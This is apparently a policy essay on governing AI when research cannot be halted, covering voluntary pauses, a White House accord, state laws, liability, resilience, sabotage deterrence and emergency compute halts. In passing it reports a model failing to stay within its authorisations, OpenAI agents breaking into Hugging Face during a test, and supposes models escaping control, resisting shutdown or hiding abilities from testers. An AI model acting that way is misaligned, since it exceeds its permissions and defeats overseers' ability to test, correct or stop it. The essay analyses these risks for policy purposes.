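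While the September pause was still in force, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up sales by shelving it, but this restrained deployment rather than research.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems were fixed.

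None of these layers limits what a company may investigate or train. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different tests. It also creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the companies keep their word, the auditors could make future pauses easier to check, but they could not order a pause.

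### Anthropic's delay and the problem of checking it

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence so far of restraint without an emergency. Amodei announced it on 30 November and said no incident had prompted it. The company first wanted to protect its next model better against theft and improve its behaviour. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for part of the delay.

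Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore accepted a delay without the large lead that its February policy had required for a pause. But it would take almost nine such delays to gain one year, and in September he had hoped for one or two.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving future models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, its researchers would be without their newest model about 12% of the time. They could presumably keep using the previous one, so the wait would probably slow research only slightly.

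Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic has given up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and was using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so lying about its plans could bring lawsuits from investors. These risks make an outright lie less likely, but they do not oblige Anthropic to keep pausing.

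Embedded evaluators could check such claims, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But the blogger Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect their trade secrets. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He now wants Congress to require evaluators and limits on speed, because a company that slows down voluntarily cannot make its competitors do the same.

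## What can governments do if research cannot be stopped?

Governments that cannot stop AI research can still influence what researchers work on and what companies release. They can also prepare society for accidents and attacks, deter rival states, and preserve the option of halting research later. The evidence is strongest for influencing the direction of research, which governments have done in other industries, and weakest for deterrence, which nobody has tried with AI.

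### Steering research with money and prices

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the term "differential technological development" for the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The policy is compatible with his completion conjecture, which doesn't fix the order in which capabilities arrive. A government could fund research on detecting deceptive models and leave private investors to fund work that only makes models more powerful. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that scientists who say cutting funding for a dangerous field is futile almost never say the same about increasing it.

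Funders first have to know which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives examples on which well-informed people disagree. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, which looks purely defensive, would make the United States more likely to attack first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom's own 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early, because it could help against dangers such as nanotechnology. Few people who worry about AI would now call that protective. Nielsen also thinks some AI safety research may have brought superintelligence closer. He has no real solution, but suggests that independent people with different views should regularly reassess what counts as protective.

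Nielsen also found Bostrom too dismissive of bans. An obstacle to research can help even if it doesn't stop everyone, just as a lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. For example, the opposition that made nuclear power expensive may have kept engineers from exploring some kinds of reactor.

The classification problem is easier when people can measure the harm, as with car exhaust. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied whether expensive fuel leads firms to invent cleaner cars. It counted patents from 3,412 firms and individual inventors, classifying those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean" and those for internal combustion engines as "dirty". To leave out trivial inventions, it included only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

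Aghion and colleagues compared firms that faced different fuel prices, because many other things change between years of cheap and expensive fuel. Firms faced different prices because fuel taxes differ between countries and each firm depends on different markets. If a firm had taken out two thirds of its patents in the United States and one third in Germany, they gave American fuel prices twice the weight of German ones, before adjusting for the size of each economy. They based these weights on patents from before 1986 and studied the years 1986 to 2005, so that later inventions could not affect the weights.

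The table shows how many more or fewer patents a firm produced when each factor was 10% higher.

| Factor | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price, including tax | +10% | −6% |
| Other firms' clean patents, in countries where the firm's inventors work | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Other firms' dirty patents in those countries | −1.7% | +1.5% |
| The firm's own past clean patents | +3.1% | No clear change |
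| The firm's own past dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |

Firms therefore tend to keep inventing in the fields they and their neighbours already know, which makes an industry's research hard to redirect. In a simulation where fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean patents caught up with the stock of dirty ones only well after 2030. A permanent 40% rise in fuel prices brought that forward to 2020.

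In the study, government research subsidies had no clear effect on clean patents, although they did increase patents for more efficient petrol engines, which most of the money was meant for. The estimated effect of fuel prices on clean patents depends somewhat on the statistical method. In one check that covered fewer years, two of the three methods found no clear effect.

Hémous (2024), in *Green Innovation and Climate Policies*, gives further evidence from a lecture by one of Aghion's co-authors. The EU's carbon market, which makes large polluters pay for their emissions, raised green innovation by about 10% among the firms it covered, compared with similar firms outside it. Hémous also sets out a model of why early action is cheaper. Researchers go where the profits are, and if both fields are equally easy to work in, the comparison is roughly

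clean reward ÷ dirty reward = (1 + subsidy) × (1 + tax)⁴ × (clean level ÷ dirty level)²

where "level" means how advanced each technology is. The exponents depend on how readily buyers switch between the two, and 4 and 2 are only illustrative. If clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology, clean research earns a quarter as much. A 300% subsidy or a 41% tax would close the gap. If the government waits until dirty technology is three times as advanced, it needs an 800% subsidy. Once clean technology has caught up, the support can end.

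AI has no unit that governments can tax the way they tax petrol by the litre. A tax on computing power would make safety experiments more expensive too, unless officials exempted them, and they would then have to decide what counts as safety. Clean cars also compete with dirty ones for the same buyers, whereas safety and ability are usually features of the same AI model. Customers will pay for safety they notice. Nielsen gives the example of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, whose crashes ruined its sales and taught other manufacturers to build safer planes. He thinks markets work badly when a harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread over many people. Governments would have to pay for protection against such harms themselves.

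A country that acts alone can also make things worse. Hémous shows that a carbon tax in one region can move dirty production elsewhere and encourage dirty innovation there, so total emissions may rise. A tax on AI training could have the same effect. Hémous recommends that a region acting alone focus on developing clean technology, which other countries can copy. For AI, this supports funding protective research and publishing it.

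Drago considers renewable energy the great success of this approach, because subsidies sustained wind and solar power until they could compete. (He says renewables produce close to half of electricity, but that is roughly their share of generating capacity. They produce about a third of electricity.) He hopes for a similar shift towards AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. He expects workers to pay for such tools, but mostly while they still have jobs. Solar power needed decades of support, and there may not be that much time to redirect AI.

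### Audits, disclosure and incident reports

Three American states now regulate the developers of the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them limits what a company may investigate or how large a model it may train.

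New York's RAISE Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, developers must publish a report on each such model by the time they deploy it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 in some cases. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The EU's AI Act may not cover such internal models. Academic research at accredited New York colleges can qualify for an exemption from the RAISE Act.

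The other two states differ mainly in timing and outside checks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and Illinois requires independent audits. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent.

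The European Commission has had much stronger powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

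Evidence from other industries suggests that the details of such rules matter a lot. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. In 2003 Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after the change. But in 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the data and attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced. Publishing information does not reliably make people safer, and a safety framework is much harder for customers to understand than a hygiene grade.

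An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on audits (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did. The researchers then had some auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and had their work rechecked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors, as the White House accord allows, will probably get similarly lenient reports.

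Auditors measured smoke in Gujarat with standard instruments, but nobody has an equivalent for measuring the danger of an AI model. An audit can establish whether a company followed its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, so they are most useful when small failures come before large ones, as they often do in aviation.

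The state laws may also change soon. After lobbying by the technology industry, California's legislators weakened their bill by dropping safety and liability provisions, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

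Since then the politics have moved towards regulation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California recommended legislation on safety standards, ongoing oversight of developers and the state's response to emergencies. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and in an exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may still move faster than Congress. Ziosi and a dozen co-authors (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, expect how California applies its law to affect AI governance around the world.

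### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law lets people injured by a product sue for compensation. Its advantage is that officials do not have to predict the danger. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for the causes itself.

The EU has revised its product liability rules to cover software, including AI, that companies sell from 9 December 2026. Victims will have to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless, and courts can make the company hand over evidence. American liability law varies by state. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The case later settled, so no higher court ruled on either point.

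Liability gives too little protection against disasters that cost more than the responsible company is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion can release a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average cost to society is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its average loss is $100 million. It will release the model if it expects to earn more than that. Liability would also fail if an accident were so catastrophic that nobody was left to sue.

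Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. Companies would also have to carry insurance. The damages would make near misses expensive, but judges would have to estimate the size of a kind of disaster that has never happened. The proposal also would not help with a danger that causes no smaller accidents first.

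### Building resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society should mainly prepare to absorb failures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them, which took about 40 years. Hospitals, banks and airlines are also slow to adopt tools that could kill people or ruin the institution. If AI spreads this slowly, institutions will have time to learn from mistakes.

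Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such policies are hard to enforce and turn the few remaining companies into single points of failure. They also want defences placed closer to the victim. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot determine whether it will be used for advertising or fraud, but an email filter can check who sent it and where its links lead. They want governments to pay for research on risks, collect evidence of failures, protect whistleblowers and strengthen ordinary institutions such as the press.

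Slow adoption protects people from a model only if the model must be adopted before it can do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them for that purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach still has some support, because OpenAI later relied partly on a conventional security measure, cutting its training off from the internet. But their forecast of decades covers the whole economy, so it is poor evidence of how soon one laboratory could have a dangerous accident.

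In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that society needs resilience whether or not AI progress is slow. Limits on a given ability weaken as training gets cheaper, they write, so society also has to avoid harmful uses, defend against those that happen, and repair the damage. When hospitals are hit by cyberattacks, for example, police could pursue the attackers, engineers could fix the software, and the hospitals could keep paper records and backups so they can continue treating patients.

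Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to accelerate defensive technology in particular. He called this "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023), where the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. He prefers defences that work without a powerful authority in charge, because the authority could misuse them. His examples include cleaner indoor air to limit epidemics, software mathematically proven to be free of certain faults, and systems that let readers add corrections to misleading posts.

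There is some evidence that AI can help defenders. The US defence agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for automatic repair systems in August 2025. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Attackers can use similar tools, and they need only one unfixed flaw. Defenders would benefit most if governments helped hospitals and water companies replace old equipment, because many of these organisations cannot install a repair quickly even when one exists.

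Biological threats are harder to defend against than software attacks, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute, and cleaner air would require work on millions of buildings. These measures would be worthwhile even if AI never helped anyone make a pathogen, since they would also reduce flu and tuberculosis. No set of defences would protect against a superintelligent system that could find weaknesses faster than people can fix them.

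### Deterring rivals

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected that if one country tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

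A state could try to stop a rival's AI project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then by attacking a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally by bombing the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought states could already do much of this, and that the threat would deter each of them from a reckless bid for dominance. To keep a conflict limited, they advised governments to agree which actions would provoke which response, and to build large data centres away from cities. Alongside deterrence, they proposed keeping chips and model weights from terrorists and strengthening American chip production.

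The analogy with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. Sabotage has to come before a rival succeeds, so a government planning it must recognise the danger in time and be confident that the attack will work. Suppose the government has a 60% chance of noticing the decisive project in time and, if it does, a 70% chance of stopping it. Its overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. In the earlier example of two countries with an agreement, a country that mainly wanted to win would still cheat if it faced a 42% chance of being stopped, because only a chance above 50% would deter it.

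In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, raised related doubts about whether states could identify the point that justified an attack, whether sabotage would work, and whether the conflict would stay limited. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need earlier and clearer limits, since the last stage of a project might go too fast for a rival to respond.

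Past sabotage had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer virus destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 but did not end the programme. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. A country whose data centres were at risk of attack would also have a reason to disperse or bury them, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

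Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang presented MAIM partly as a description of how states will behave anyway, and they may be right. A government that thought its rival was about to gain permanent dominance would surely consider sabotage. A hotline and clear warnings are therefore worth having. But sabotage isn't a good substitute for an agreement, because a mistaken attack could start a war over a project that was never dangerous.

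### Preparing for a later halt

A government that cannot stop AI research now may be able to do so after a frightening accident or an agreement with a rival. It would then need to know where the chips are, have the legal power to stop a training run, and employ people who could check that the run had stopped. Chip tracking and established verification methods would meet some of these needs.

It helps to write the rules for a pause beforehand, as stock exchanges do. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% in a day, except shortly before closing. This happened four times in March 2020, and nobody had to decide at the time whether the fall was serious enough. A government could decide in advance that certain events, such as a model escaping its developer's control, would pause large training runs until inspectors had found the cause.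 It could also rehearse the procedure with the companies. But AI has no equivalent of a share index, so people would have to judge whether the event had happened, and the company concerned would have an interest in denying it.

Buterin described a more drastic mechanism in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), for use if liability law proved too weak. Large-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it keep running only if three international bodies each provide a signature every week. The same signatures would authorize every machine in the world, so nobody could shut down some machines while keeping others running. He thought this could reduce the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

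This design gives each of the three bodies the power to stop everything. If each has only a 1% chance in any week of wrongly refusing to sign, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false halt in a year is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶ = 79%

since three bodies would make 156 decisions. Requiring two signatures out of three would reduce the chance to about 1.5%, but would also make a justified halt harder, because two bodies would have to refuse. The mechanism is also very blunt. It would interrupt hospitals and safety researchers along with everybody else, whereas a rule against new training could leave existing models running.

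The supply of chips gives governments some time to prepare. Nielsen notes that a single Dutch company, ASML, has an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. People in the industry told him its lead was surprisingly hard to copy, and he thought copying it might take well over a decade. While the monopoly lasts, a few governments can require safety features in nearly all new advanced chips. Features that manufacturers add later will not affect chips already in use.

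Preparing for a halt has risks. Companies that expect one may hurry to train their largest models before it begins. A government could use its emergency powers against a company it dislikes, so courts and legislators should have to renew any halt after a fixed period. Politicians may also treat preparation as a substitute for action and never agree that it is time for a halt.

### If one system could do irreversible harm

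Nearly all these measures assume that people can learn from a failure and correct it. Supporters of a ban think this will stop being true. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, it might prevent anyone from switching it off, and no fine, lawsuit or software repair would help afterwards. The danger could also arise before release, when a law that applies only at sale would not yet cover the system.

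The objection is serious, and the break-ins of 2026 have made it more credible. The developers regained control, so the break-ins did not show that a model could resist a determined shutdown. But a regulator who waited for proof of that would act only after the disaster had happened.

Governments can partly address the problem by regulating AI earlier in its development. New York's reports on internal use begin to do this. A licence that required isolation from the internet and tests during training would go further, without forbidding anyone to study new methods. But testers may miss a dangerous ability if the model hides it.

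A ban may also fail to prevent the disaster, because a secret project could continue. It would restrict freedom and forgo the benefits of research, as already described, and a government that relied entirely on it would be badly prepared if it failed. The possibility of irreversible harm therefore strengthens the case for restriction, but whether a particular restriction is justified also depends on how likely the harm is and how much the restriction would reduce it.

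The objection does refute the position that governments can leave development alone and regulate only products. That approach is reasonable if society can survive the worst accident and learn from it. Anyone unsure about this has good reason to want some checks before release, even if they don't support a ban.

### Which options depend on whether research can be stopped?

Some of these measures are worth taking whether or not governments can restrain research, while others help only if a particular assumption is true.

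| Option | If research continues | If governments can restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and independent audits | Officials learn about dangers sooner | Inspectors need much the same information |
| Better software security and disease control | Fewer attacks and accidents do serious damage | Existing models and secret projects remain dangerous |
| Funding for protective research | Defences may arrive before the threats | Researchers make use of the time a halt provides |
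| Liability for harm | Companies have a reason to prevent ordinary accidents | The same, for models still in use |
| Chip records and a legal power to halt | Of limited use, mainly against smuggling | Essential |
| Threats of sabotage | Useful only if states can identify the decisive project | They could destroy the trust that an agreement needs |
| Regulating only released products | Enough only if no model is catastrophic before release | Too little to enforce a halt |

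The first four are the easiest to justify, because people who disagree about superintelligence can support them for different reasons. The value of chip records depends more on a halt becoming possible, but they cost little and would be very hard to create in an emergency. Strong central control of chips would be valuable during a justified halt, but dangerous if a government wanted to silence its critics.

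Threats of sabotage depend on the most assumptions. They make sense only if superintelligence is near, if it would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and if a rival could detect it in advance. A government that doubts any of these would do better to spend the money defending its own hospitals, power stations and laboratories.
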